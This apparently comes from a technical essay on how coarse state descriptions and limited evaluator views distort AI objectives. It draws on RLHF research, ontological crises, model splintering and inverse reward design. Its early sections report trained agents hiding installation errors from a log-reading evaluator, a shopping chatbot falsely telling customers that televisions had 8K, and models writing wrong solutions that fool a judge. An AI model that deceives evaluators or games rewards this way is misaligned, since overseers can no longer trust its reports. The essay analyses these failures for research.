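In one of their examples, an AI agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs those drivers. The evaluator sees only a log. Installing the drivers adds 1 to the reward, successfully installing CUDA adds 10, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. The agent can also add a command that keeps error messages out of the log. Hiding a failure this way subtracts another 1, because the evaluator dislikes having errors hidden.

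Suppose the CUDA installation works half the time. If the log mentions the drivers but not CUDA, the evaluator thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped after the drivers, which is worth 1, or to have hidden a failure, which is worth 1 − 5 − 1 = −5. The evaluator therefore values this log at −2 on average, and a log that shows a failure at −4.

| Plan | True value | Value to the evaluator |
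|---|---|---|
| Install the drivers and stop | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 |

The agent learns to hide errors because a hidden failure looks better to the evaluator than a reported one. It would learn to report them if the evaluator put the probability of a hidden failure, given a silent log, above 5/6. Under the policy the agent learns, the true probability is 1.

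Lang and colleagues call this failure *deceptive inflation*. A policy shows deceptive inflation if, compared with the truly best policy, evaluators overestimate it more on average and it looks better to them. Here they overestimate each hidden failure by 3, which averages 1.5 over all attempts, and they never overestimate the plan that logs errors. The definition does not require the agent to intend anything.

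The second failure they describe is *overjustification*, in which a policy is worse than an alternative but evaluators underestimate it less. Suppose the CUDA installation works only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers. Suppose also that the evaluator thinks there is a 0.9 probability that a silent log means a hidden failure. Stopping is worth 1, but the evaluator values it at −4.4. Trying CUDA and logging any error is worth −2.5, and the evaluator values it correctly. The agent therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail, to show that it is not hiding anything.

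In this case, the agent would not learn to stop, however suspicious people were of a silent log. Stopping always produces a silent log. Trying CUDA and hiding any error produces a silent log 90% of the time and a visible success otherwise, so it scores higher on average whatever score a silent log gets. The cleaning robot had the same problem with its "clean" and "dirty" cells.

Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two failures occurs whenever RLHF picks a policy that isn't truly the best and the best policy doesn't look best to evaluators. A policy's value to the evaluator is its true value, plus the average overestimate, minus the average underestimate. If the chosen policy looks better than the best one but has a lower true value, then its overestimate must be larger, which is deceptive inflation, or its underestimate must be smaller, which is overjustification. The theorem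 assumes that each state always produces the same observation and that evaluators calculate expected returns. Real people don't calculate this way, but Lang and colleagues expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad.

### When comparisons reveal the true return

Part of the problem is that the standard algorithm doesn't account for the evaluator's limited view. If it were given the exact beliefs the evaluator would form after seeing any log, it could search for returns that would explain the evaluator's choices under those beliefs.

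Lang and colleagues show that an evaluator makes the same choices under two return functions if their averages under the evaluator's beliefs differ by the same constant for every possible observation. The evaluator's comparisons therefore can't rule out any change to the return that averages zero for every observation, provided that some assignment of rewards to states could produce it. If no nonzero change meets both conditions, the comparisons determine the true return up to a constant, which doesn't affect the choice of policy.

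Some ambiguity remains in the CUDA example because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely, adding 100 to the reward for success with errors suppressed and subtracting 100 from the reward for success without suppression does not change the evaluator's choices. But an agent trained on the altered rewards would have a strong incentive to suppress errors.

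In another example, the agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a Python library. The default log shows nothing about NumPy if the installation succeeds, so the evaluator can't tell success from stopping after Python. But the algorithm can work out the value of stopping from cases the evaluator can tell apart. Rewards add up, so if doing nothing is worth 0, the value of stopping after Python is the value of installing Python and then failing to install NumPy, minus the value of failing to install NumPy without installing Python first. The algorithm can then use that result and the value the evaluator gives the silent log to find the value of a successful NumPy installation.

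Lang and colleagues tested both algorithms with simulated evaluators in four versions of these examples. Standard RLHF chose the wrong policy in all four. The algorithm that accounted for beliefs chose the right one in three, although Lang and colleagues attributed one of these successes to luck because the return was still ambiguous. It failed in the first CUDA case above, where the agent kept hiding errors.

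### Modeling what evaluators believe

Lang and Forré assume that people think in terms of a few *features*, such as whether the ball is in the hand, because nobody could write down a person's beliefs about every possible sequence of states. A behavior's true return is the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much the person values it. When giving feedback, the person applies the same values to the features they believe are present. If an evaluator praises a hand in front of a ball because they think the hand has grasped it, the algorithm should infer that they value grasping.

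Suppose the cleaning robot's evaluators see a photograph of a clean room, think there is a 5% chance of damage outside the frame, and score it 7. If *x* is the value of "clean" and *y* the value of "damaged", then *x* + 0.05*y* = 7, which many pairs of values satisfy. A second photograph shows a clean room with a broken vase, and the evaluators score it −50, so *x* + *y* = −50. Together the equations give *x* = 10 and *y* = −60, so an undamaged clean room is worth 10 and a damaged one −50.

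Lang and Forré prove that this works whenever the feature combinations that actually occur are weighted sums of the combinations that evaluators believe they see. The weights can be negative. The second photograph doesn't have to come from the robot, because evaluators can also judge simulated situations. Designers could therefore choose a few revealing cases instead of giving evaluators a full view.

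But the algorithm needs to be told that evaluators assume a 5% chance of damage, and which rooms are really damaged, so that it can apply the −60 to the right ones. Small errors about beliefs may not matter much. If evaluators really assume 4%, they score the first photograph 7.6, and an algorithm that uses 5% puts the value of an undamaged room at about 10.6 instead of 10. Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this result for cases without ambiguity. A missing feature is more serious. If the list includes "damaged" but does not distinguish a scratch from a broken vase, the two remain in one cell.

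Lang and Forré admit that nobody has a full list of the features people use. They suggest that a large AI model's internal representations might serve as a substitute, but leave this to future experiments.

### Satisfied customers with the wrong television

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how a customer's limited view of products affects a chatbot's shopping advice. The chatbot could see a table of three products with their features and prices. The customer needed a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, but could not see the features and had to ask. Buying a product without the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so the best score was 1.

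The researchers trained small language models on ratings from a larger model that played the customer. In the standard version, the simulated customer rated the chatbot straight after the conversation. During training, satisfaction rose while true utility fell below zero. One chatbot told a customer that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, when none did. The customer could not distinguish "the television has 8K" from "the chatbot falsely says that it has 8K", so both states fell in the same cell.

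In the other version, the simulated customer learned something about how the purchase had turned out before rating the chatbot. The outcome depended on the product, not on what the chatbot had said about it, so false claims no longer helped the chatbot's rating. Two hundred people then tried the resulting chatbots, half using each kind.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before outcome (1–5) | Rating after outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
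|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

A company that collected ratings only at the end of each conversation would have found the two chatbots equally good. Customers who used the first would, on average, have been better off buying nothing.

An earlier experiment found that a time limit can also restrict what evaluators see. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. RLHF raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward, but hardly changed how often the answers and programs were correct. People approved 30% of the wrong programs before training and 48% afterwards. They could write their own tests for the programs,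 but the trained model's wrong programs often passed them all and were also harder to read.

### Would better-informed evaluators solve the problem?

Showing evaluators more would prevent many of these failures. In the CUDA example, showing them the agent's commands as well as the log would be enough. A hidden failure would then score −5 and a reported one −4, so the agent would learn to report errors. The television experiment supports this, since information about the outcome made the chatbot much more useful.

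*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) points out that inspecting what agents did becomes expensive as they take on more complex tasks, so evaluators rely on partial evidence. Whoever chooses that evidence determines which states the evaluators can't tell apart. In the study with 200 people, buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, but people who bought nothing got no further information. Someone who left because the chatbot wrongly said that no television had 8K would never find out that one did. A chatbot trained on such ratings would get the same feedback for that mistake as for an honest "no". The ratings would also leave out harms that appear years after a purchase.

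Evaluators can also fail to recognize a difference even when they can see the relevant information. Lang and Forré give the example of a person who may read a whole mathematical proof and still be unable to tell whether it is correct. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied a similar case with an AI judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A language model solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged whether each answer was right. The judge could see the problem and the written solution, which in principle is enough to check the answer. But during training, the first model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so the reward kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall.

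Kenton and colleagues then added a critic that argued against each solution. This kept accuracy from falling and raised its peak from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a model trained with an answer key. A critic can therefore help a judge notice differences it would otherwise miss. But in early trials without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, whether or not the solution was correct. A more capable judge also helps but may only slow the decline. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), small judges that reasoned before scoring led to less reward hacking than those that did not, though quality still fell as training continued.

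Adding more evaluators does not help if they all make the same mistake. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An AI judge graded the answers without an answer key. To teach the models to abstain when unsure, the judge accepted only answers it rated more than 98% likely to be right. It rated "Rome" 96% likely to be the capital of the Roman Republic, so it rejected that answer.

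Twelve of the model's correct answers to the 750 training questions named capitals of former states, and the judge rejected eleven of them. After training, when new questions asked for such capitals, the model refused to name 98% of them, although it could name them all before. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94% of the refused capitals right. The model had learned to treat former states as a single cell, and a few verdicts had set the reward for the whole cell.

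A majority vote of five judges caused almost the same loss, because the judges had the same doubts. Overall accuracy and the abstention rate did not reveal the problem. Models graded with an answer key refused at most 2% of the questions about these capitals, but a judge is needed only when there is no answer key.

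## Carrying an objective into a more detailed model

Suppose the cleaning robot's objective gives every clean room the value 7, and the robot later improves its model of the house. It can now distinguish clean rooms with something broken from clean rooms with nothing broken, and it knows how often each cleaning method produces each kind of room. Its objective has no entry for either kind. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an *ontological crisis*. The system has changed its ontology, meaning the set of states its model uses, and its old goal may not be well defined in the new one.

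### One number for two new cells

Scrubbing damages something in 5% of the rooms it cleans. If 7 was the right average for scrubbing, then the value *x* of an undamaged clean room and the value *y* of a damaged one must satisfy

0.95*x* + 0.05*y* = 7.

This is Jeffrey's averaging rule again, and infinitely many pairs satisfy it.

| Undamaged (*x*) | Damaged (*y*) | Scrub | Blast |
|---|---|---|---|
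| 10 | −50 | 5.6 | −7.6 |
| 7.37 | 0 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| 7 | 7 | 5.6 | 6.65 |
| 0 | 140 | 5.6 | 39.9 |

The first row has the designer's true values. The values in the last row would make the robot want to break things. Scrubbing scores 5.6 in every row because the equation fixes its average. Blasting scores 4.9 + 0.25*y*, where *y* is the value of a damaged room, so it scores higher than scrubbing whenever *y* is more than 2.8. The old objective doesn't determine whether the designer's value for *y* is above or below 2.8. Splitting a cell into more pieces makes this worse because it adds unknown values while there is still only one equation.

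Even the equation depends on an assumption about where the 7 came from. A designer who was picturing blasting, which damages 30% of the rooms it cleans, would have meant 0.7*x* + 0.3*y* = 7, which *x* = 10 and *y* = 0 would satisfy. A designer who never thought about damage may have meant that an undamaged room is worth 7, which leaves *y* undetermined.

### De Blanc's map between models

De Blanc's example of a crisis is a system that aims to keep part of a room at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the system adopts quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms. The designer could instead define the goal over the system's own sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because the designer cares about the room, not the readings, and the system might manipulate the readings.

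De Blanc instead translates the new model into the old one. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. At every step the system acts, the model moves to a new state with some probability, and that state produces an observation. The translation φ gives each new state a probability distribution over the old states, and the new utility is

u_new(*s*′) = Σ φ(*s* | *s*′) × u_old(*s*), summed over the old states *s*.

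If a new state corresponds to one old state with probability 0.3 and to another with probability 0.7, its utility is 0.3 times the first old state's utility plus 0.7 times the second's.

To find φ, de Blanc looks for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that make the two models agree as closely as possible. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting an action's effect there and translating the result back should give nearly the same answer as predicting the effect directly in the new model. The same should hold in reverse, and both models should predict similar observations. De Blanc measures the disagreements with a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions and searches for the translations that minimize their sum.

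De Blanc tried this on a system whose model is a corridor with four positions, with a utility of 1 for the right-hand end and 0 for the rest. The system can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. The search got stuck at several different answers, but the best of ten runs matched each end with the corresponding end and divided the new middle position about equally between the two old middle ones. The right-hand end therefore keeps its utility of 1 and every other position gets 0, which is the intuitive answer. The new middle position is not a piece of any single old one, so the example also shows that the method can handle changes that are not refinements.

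Splitting the robot's "clean" state into damaged and undamaged rooms is a harder case. De Blanc requires the translation to depend only on the structure of the two models. If damaged and undamaged rooms respond to the robot's actions in the same way, and the old model's observations don't distinguish them, the natural translation maps both to "clean". Both are then worth 7, so the robot blasts the room.

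No other translation could give the right values either. Every new utility is an average of old ones, so it must lie between the lowest and highest of them, here 0 and 7, and can't be −50. The robot might still choose correctly by luck. A broken vase leaves debris, so the translation might treat a damaged room as partly "dirty". If it gives "dirty" more than about 61% of the weight, the damaged room's value falls far enough that the robot chooses scrubbing. But a neatly broken vase would then lower the room's value less than a messily broken one.

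De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large models. It suits the corridor because the goal was a place that could be identified by its structure in both models. A vase's value, however, comes from its owners' opinion of it, which neither of the robot's models contains.

### Model splintering

In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong describes a broader problem, *model splintering*, in which the concepts used to build a goal or reward function break down. One example is the ether, which physicists once thought filled space and later dropped from their theories.

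Armstrong gives formal definitions in *Technical model refinement formalism* (2020). A model consists of a set of features, a set of possible environments built from them, and probabilities. A refinement comes with a map *q* from environments in the new model to environments in the old one. A *refactoring* of the old reward R is a new reward R\* with

R\*(*e*) = R(*q*(*e*))

for each new environment *e* that the map covers. The reward *splinters* if it does not have exactly one natural refactoring, where "natural" means roughly that the new reward is simple.

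In the robot example, if *q* sends both kinds of clean room to the old "clean", there is only one refactoring. It gives 7 to both and is about as simple as a reward can be. By the definition above, nothing has splintered, so a robot that checked for splintering would find no problem and would blast the room.

The result is different if the old model covered only undamaged rooms, perhaps because nothing ever broke during training. The map then doesn't cover damaged rooms, and the old reward can be extended to them in at least two simple ways. One rewards any clean room, and the other rewards only undamaged clean rooms, treating damaged rooms like dirty ones. The two agree on every old case but disagree on rooms that are clean and damaged, so the reward splinters. Armstrong's examples include happiness and smiling, which can occur together in one model but separately in the next.

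Whether the robot notices the problem therefore depends on whether "clean" already included damaged rooms that nobody had thought about. On de Canson's view of awareness, it did, because a new possibility was always part of some catch-all. A system following Armstrong's definition would do better to assume it did not, and to treat every old cell as covering only the kinds of case people had considered.

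*Reward splintering for AI design* proposes that when a reward splinters, the system should choose among the possible extensions using people's preferences about how to extend their values, such as preferences for consistency, simplicity and analogy with other values. If several extensions are still plausible, the system should use a conservative mix of them. In the robot example, one extension assigns a damaged room a value of 7 and the other assigns it 0. Using the lower value makes scrubbing worth 5.32 and blasting 4.66, so the robot scrubs. Using the average, 3.5, makes scrubbing worth 5.46 and blasting 5.65, so it blasts. The robot therefore chooses correctly only with the more pessimistic mix, and both extensions value a damaged room far above −50.

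### Utilities that do not rest on ultimate states

De Blanc and Armstrong both translate a utility from one set of states to another. Abram Demski argues in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) that utilities do not have to be about fully described states.

Demski argues against a view he calls *reductive utility*. In this view, beliefs are about complete physical configurations of the universe, and a utility function assigns each configuration a number that a computer could calculate. Someone who cares about beauty would then need a utility function that can calculate beauty from an arrangement of quarks. If physicists replace quarks with something else in their theories, the function needs new inputs.

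Demski prefers the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, which assigns utilities to events such as "the room is clean". A complete world would be an event that specifies every detail, and the framework does not require any such event to exist. A robot that values clean rooms can then change its theory of matter without rewriting its goal, as long as it can still judge whether a room is clean.

Demski also thinks this allows goals that no program can evaluate on whole histories. In one example, pushing a button on any day is worth 10 and never pushing it is worth −10. A program that searches a history for the push will run forever if there isn't one. But a decision maker can assign a probability to "I never push it", revise it each day, and act on the result. A critical review published with the essay replies that these probabilities can also be impossible to compute, for example if a randomly chosen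 program determines when the push happens.

The same review agrees that changes of ontology are a real problem, but says the framework offers at best a hint of a solution, because it does not specify how a decision maker builds its propositions or revises their desirabilities after new observations. The robot's split supports this criticism, because every row of the first table meets the framework's requirement that 0.95*x* + 0.05*y* equal 7.

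The forum post *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* defends the same framework on different grounds. It proposes that a theory of choice should cover every proposition the decision maker can entertain, including those about its own actions, and leave out everything it considers impossible. Savage's theory doesn't meet the second requirement because its list of actions includes impossible ones.

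Both requirements concern what the decision maker can think about now. A robot that has never considered damage does not have "clean and damaged" on its list of propositions. The proposition can be added later, but Jeffrey's rule only relates the values of propositions already on the same list. Demski's argument removes one source of crises, since a goal stated in everyday terms can survive a change in physical theory. It helps less when the everyday term turns out to cover two things that people value differently.

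### Reverse Bayesianism

Economists have studied the same kind of change in people, under the name *growing awareness*. Ordinary Bayesian learning removes possibilities, so Bayes's rule does not apply when growing awareness adds new ones. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) gives the example of the first Europeans to catch syphilis, a consequence that nobody in Europe had included in their plans.

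Karni and Vierø start from a list of actions and a list of consequences. A state specifies which consequence each action would have, so two actions and two consequences give four states. Discovering a third consequence adds five states and leaves the original four unchanged. Discovering a third action instead splits each of the four states in two, one for each consequence the new action could have.

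Axioms about preferences before and after a discovery imply that the old states keep their relative probabilities. If one state was twice as likely as another, it is still twice as likely afterwards. If both states have split, the total probability of the first state's pieces is still twice that of the second's. Old consequences also keep their utilities, because one axiom requires people to rank lotteries over familiar prizes as they did before the discovery.

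Suppose the robot knows only one action, scrubbing, which leaves a room "clean" with probability 0.8 and "dirty" with probability 0.2. It then discovers a third outcome, "clean but damaged", and gives it a probability of 0.04. If the robot treats this as a new consequence, the rule divides the remaining 0.96 in the old ratio of four to one, giving 0.768 for "clean" and 0.192 for "dirty". The correct figures are 0.76 and 0.20, because every damaged room used to count as clean. If the robot instead treats damage as a split of "clean", the damaged and undamaged cases together keep the probability of 0.8, and "dirty" correctly keeps 0.2. The rule is therefore safer for splits than for additions, but someone has to know whether the new outcome is a split or an addition.

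The theory does not determine the probability of the new event. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory does not determine a person's starting probabilities either, and that one can infer both from the person's preferences. This is a fair answer for a person who has preferences about the new cases, but a robot whose designer has never expressed an opinion about damaged rooms has no such preferences to use. The theory also does not determine the utility of the new consequence, and the old "clean" keeps its utility of 7, although an undamaged room is really worth 10.

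Steele and Stefánsson object that thinking of a new possibility can change the relative probabilities of old ones. In their cinema example, the person who realises that the dialogue might be easy or hard to follow may also realise that this cinema prefers films with easy dialogue, and that such films tend to be thrillers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they first thought a thriller and a comedy equally likely. They now think there is an 80% chance that the dialogue is easy, and that 70% of films with easy dialogue and 30% of the rest are thrillers. The probability of a thriller rises from 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

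A defender of the rule could reply that the person first noticed a distinction, which changed nothing, and then used what they knew about the cinema. But people rarely experience these as separate steps, and a rule that applies only to the first would not predict what they end up believing. The objection also applies to the robot. When it begins to distinguish damaged rooms, it may infer that a hard-to-clean room is likely to be full of fragile things, and change its estimates of how well each method cleans.

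Steele and Stefánsson, as summarised by London and Mohseni, replace the rule with conditions on what people expect. A person's present probability for an event should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to have after becoming aware of more, and they should not expect their preferences to change direction. These conditions are weaker than Kim's refinement stability because they allow preferences to change as long as the person had no reason to predict it.

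In a later paper, Karni and Vierø (2016) model people who anticipate discoveries. These people assign a probability to meeting a consequence they cannot yet imagine, and a utility to that prospect. A robot that did the same could be wary of unfamiliar methods, but once it discovered that vases can break, it would still need to know how bad that was.

### Revising utilities as well

Karni and Vierø change only the probabilities. Dietrich argues that utilities also have to change, and derives rules for both from six axioms modeled on Savage's. The rules apply to whatever a person described in the same way before and after the change:

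- The utilities of outcomes that stay the same may be rescaled, by multiplying them all by a positive number and adding a constant.
- The probabilities of events that stay the same are all multiplied by the same number.
- Enough events keep their probabilities exactly to serve as a fixed standard, as coin tosses might.

If someone splits one outcome and leaves the states alone, the probabilities do not change, and the other outcomes keep the same utilities up to rescaling. The rules place no condition on the two new outcomes. In the robot's case, they do not constrain "dirty" either, because it is the only outcome left unsplit and rescaling can turn a single number into any other. The robot could therefore end up with any values for its three outcomes.

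Dietrich calls a person "classical" if their utility for a coarse outcome is always a weighted average of the utilities of its parts. This assumption restores the equation 0.95*x* + 0.05*y* = 7. But Dietrich offers it as a benchmark and doubts that it describes people with limited awareness. Someone who had weighed up the parts of an outcome would presumably have noticed them. Without this restriction, a person may value a clean room at 7 and later value an undamaged one at 5 and a damaged one at −50, even though no weighted average of 5 and −50 is 7.

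Probabilities can behave in the same way. In one of Dietrich's examples, someone thinks war between two countries is likely, then considers separately whether each would attack the other and finds both attacks implausible. Dietrich's rules allow this because "war" no longer exists as a single state after the split. Karni and Vierø's rule for split states would not allow it.

The looser theory seems more realistic about how designers choose numbers, but that makes it less useful to a robot trying to work backwards from a given number. If a designer's 7 doesn't have to be an average of anything, even the equation may be wrong.

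### London and Mohseni's theorem

London and Mohseni ask whether it is worth looking for new distinctions at all. In their model, the decision maker takes an action *A* and distinguishes two ways of carrying it out, which it had not previously considered. It does not know in advance what it will think of them, but it has a probability distribution over the possible results. Let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be the utilities it will assign to the two ways, and *q* the probability that *A* would have meant the first. The *refinement reflection principle* requires its present utility for *A* to be

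U₀(*A*) = E[*q* × *u*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *u*₂],

where E is the average over everything it might conclude. A decision maker who expects to think better of *A* after reflection should already think better of it now.

The second assumption, *refinement uncertainty*, is that *u*₁ and *u*₂ have some chance of differing. If *A* is currently a best action, thinking before acting has a strictly positive expected value, because a decision maker who does not refine *A* gets the average of *u*₁ and *u*₂, weighted by *q*, while one who refines it can choose the better of the two. The better one is never below the average and is above it whenever they differ.

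Suppose the robot values scrubbing at 5.6 and notices that it can scrub with a soft brush or a stiff one. It expects one brush to be worth 7.6 and the other 3.6, but does not yet know which. If it didn't find out, it would pick a brush at random and get 5.6 on average, as the principle requires. Once it works out which is better, it gets 7.6.

London and Mohseni extend the argument to conflicts. Someone torn between honesty and compassion may find a version of an action that is better on both counts, and then doesn't need to decide how much each is worth. In bargaining, the arborist and the baker want different parts of the orange, so each can get everything they care about instead of half. Even in a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, splitting an action into more specific versions is expected to help, unless the rules guarantee that the game stays zero-sum, as in chess or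 poker.

London and Mohseni conclude that a rational decision maker should treat its utilities as provisional and refine them before maximizing. Their proofs assume that refining has no cost. They also show that if each refinement has a fixed cost and the gains shrink towards zero, the decision maker should stop when the next gain would be less than the cost.

### A split state cannot be chosen

The theorem is about distinguishing actions. Once the robot distinguishes the two brushes, it can pick one, so the proof can replace an average with the better of two values. That step doesn't work when the state "clean" is split into "undamaged" and "damaged", because the robot can't choose which of them results. It can only choose a cleaning method, which has a 5% or 30% chance of causing damage.

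Splitting a state can still help by changing which action looks best. In this invented example, the robot treats the designer's 7 as the correct average for scrubbing but is unsure what the designer thinks of damage. It considers two possibilities equally likely. Either damage makes no difference and a clean room is worth 7 whether or not it is damaged, or a damaged clean room is worth −50 and an undamaged one 10.

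| | Damage doesn't matter | Damage matters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrub | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Blast | 6.65 | −7.6 | −0.475 |

If the robot has to act now, it should scrub, for an expected value of 5.6. If it can first find out which column is right, it will blast in the first case and scrub in the second, for an average of 6.125, a gain of 0.525.

Now suppose that the less serious possibility is a damaged room worth 0 instead of 7. Blasting is then worth 4.9 in that column, which is still less than 5.6. The robot will scrub no matter what it learns, so the information produces no gain. Splitting an action produces a gain whenever the two versions differ, but splitting a state does so only if the difference is large enough to change which action the robot chooses.

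The expected gain from splitting a state is never negative here, for the same reason as in a theorem I. J. Good published in 1967, which shows that free information about the world cannot lower a rational person's expected utility. London and Mohseni note that the theorem can fail if the person's actions affect the states, or if other people respond to what the person has learned. Neither is a problem in the table, because the designer's opinion of broken vases does not depend on how the robot cleans.

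### Reflection for an objective someone else wrote

These guarantees depend on the reflection principle, which is plausible for people reflecting on their own values. Someone who knows they will think less of an action tomorrow has a reason to think less of it today. But an objective that a designer gives an optimizer is a fixed set of numbers, which stay the same even if everyone involved expects that a closer look would lower them.

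In the last example, the specified objective assigns 7 to any clean room and values blasting at 6.65, while the robot's expectation of the refined value is −0.475. For scrubbing, both figures are 5.6. The principle therefore holds for scrubbing, the action the designer had in mind, but fails for blasting. It would hold for every action only if the number for each cell equaled the expected average for each action that can lead to that cell. This is the condition for a correct ranking, with expected values in place of known ones.

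An objective whose errors average zero can still mislead a system that optimizes it. Suppose ten actions are all truly worth 0, and the objective independently scores each of them at either 1 or −1, with equal probability. The system picks an action that scores 1 unless all ten score −1, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. Examining that action more closely would lower its estimated value from 1 to 0. The reflection principle would require actions that score 1 to be worth 1 on average, which is a stronger condition than having errors that average zero.

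Training can also make a reward stop satisfying the principle. For the agent that learned to special-case its tests, a reward of 0.89 for passing matched the expected refined value at first, but not after twenty rounds of training. To satisfy the principle at both times, a designer would have to predict the effects of training and change the reward to match.

Assuming refinement uncertainty raises a different difficulty, because a robot that applies Armstrong's refactoring has no such uncertainty. It is certain that both kinds of clean room are worth 7, so examining the distinction could never change its choice, and it would give up nothing to do so. The gain of 0.525 exists only for a robot that treats the 7 as evidence of what the designer wants and allows that the designer might care about the vase.

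## Detecting and correcting a state description that is too coarse

If the 7 for a clean room is only evidence of what the designer wants, the designer or the robot can look for more evidence. The most direct way is to inspect what the cell contains.

### Testing a cell

To test a cell, the designer tries each action under consideration several times, keeps the cases that end in the cell, examines them closely and gives each one a value. The average of these values for an action estimates m(*c*, *a*), the number the cell should have for that action. The designer then replaces the cell's single number with these averages and checks whether the ranking of the actions changes.

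After enough inspections, the cleaning robot's designer would find averages of about 7 for scrubbing and −8 for blasting. Blasting's score would then fall from 6.65 to −7.6, reversing the ranking. The designer doesn't have to anticipate damage, because the sample will include broken vases, which show where to split the cell.

Rough averages often suffice. Scrubbing is worth 5.6 and blasting cleans a room with probability 0.95, so blasting is better only if the rooms it cleans are worth more than 5.6 / 0.95 ≈ 5.9 on average. If an undamaged room is worth 10 and a damaged one −50, fewer than 7% of those rooms can be damaged. In fact 30% are, so inspecting ten of them would reveal at least one damaged room 97% of the time.

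Rare disasters are much harder to find. If one clean room in 1,000 has a gas leak worth −20,000, the leaks lower the average value of a clean room by 20, but 1,000 inspections have a 37% chance of finding none.

The test also covers only the behavior in the sample, so a designer has to repeat it as the system changes. The coding agent that learned to special-case its tests would have done well at the start of training, when 89% of its passing programs were correct, and badly twenty rounds later.

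### The expected value of a refinement

Inspections take time, so it helps to know in advance which split is worth the effort. Poh and Horvitz define the *expected value of refinement* as

EVR = E[max μ(*a*)] − max E[μ(*a*)],

where μ(*a*) is the expected utility that the refined model will give to action *a*, and both maxima are over the actions. Before doing the work, the decision maker has only a probability distribution over these figures. The first term is the average result of refining the model and then choosing. The second is the result of choosing now.

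In the party problem, splitting rain into downpour and drizzle made the patio the better choice. Suppose the host has only rough ideas of three of the new values. A drizzle on the patio is worth between 0.05 and 0.15, a downpour in the house between 0.67 and 0.77, and a drizzle in the house between 0.57 and 0.67, with every value in each range equally likely. The patio is then worth between 0.61 and 0.63, averaging 0.62, and the house between 0.59 and 0.63, averaging 0.61.

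If the host worked out the exact values, the house would turn out to be the better location one time in six, by 0.005 on average. The expected value of working them out is therefore about 0.0008. Poh and Horvitz's paper gives 0.3008, which must be a misprint because neither location can be worth more than 0.63. Their integral comes to 0.6208, and subtracting 0.62 leaves 0.0008.

Listing the two kinds of rain with rough values moved the party from the house, at 0.61, to the patio, at 0.62. That gain of 0.01 is more than ten times what careful thought about the exact values would then add. Working out the chance of rain in the original two-column table was worth more than either step, about 0.022 if the chance could be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.5.

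Poh and Horvitz subtract the cost of the assessment and of solving a larger model from the value of each refinement. They carry out whichever refinement has the highest net value, and stop when none has a positive net value. To keep this manageable, they usually look only one step ahead, so they can miss two splits that help only in combination.

The method requires someone to have thought of the split and to have some idea of what the new values might be. Poh and Horvitz suspect that experienced analysts have such ideas, and suggest that automated systems could collect statistics on the results of past refinements. The cleaning robot's gain of 0.525 from learning whether its designer minded damage is also an expected value of refinement. The robot gained it only because it was unsure what its designer wanted.

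### Inverse reward design

A robot can get that uncertainty by considering how its designer chose the reward. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that designers pick a reward that works well in the situations they have in mind, which they call the training environment. In their model,

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V),

where V is the average true reward that the robot would earn in the training environment by following the stated reward, and β is higher for more skillful designers. The robot starts with a prior over possible true rewards and updates it by Bayes's rule.

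In one example, a robot crosses a grid of dirt and grass to reach a target. Its designer never thought of lava, and the training environment contains none. A true reward that penalizes lava therefore explains the designer's choice of stated reward just as well as one that ignores it, so the robot remains as unsure about lava as it was before seeing the stated reward.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used training maps with 70% dirt and 30% grass, then tested the robot on maps with 5% lava. The robot treated the stated reward as evidence about the true one. It drew a sample of possible true rewards and chose the route with the highest worst-case reward across that sample. It mostly went around the lava, whereas a robot that took the stated reward literally would drive straight through.

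In a harder version, the robot had no label for lava and saw each square only as a list of 50 measurements. It still avoided lava when the designer had fitted the reward directly to those measurements. Every method did worse when a classifier first labeled each square as dirt, grass or target. Such a classifier has to give lava one of those three labels, so the robot plans as if lava were familiar terrain.

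Suppose the cleaning robot can detect damage, an undamaged clean room is worth 10, and the designer considered only two actions, scrubbing and doing nothing. The stated value of 7 makes the robot scrub, which is correct as long as a damaged room is worth more than −190. The robot might therefore treat any value from −100 to 10 as plausible for a damaged room.

| Value of a damaged clean room | Scrub | Blast |
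|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.0 | 9.5 |
| −100 | 3.6 | −21.9 |

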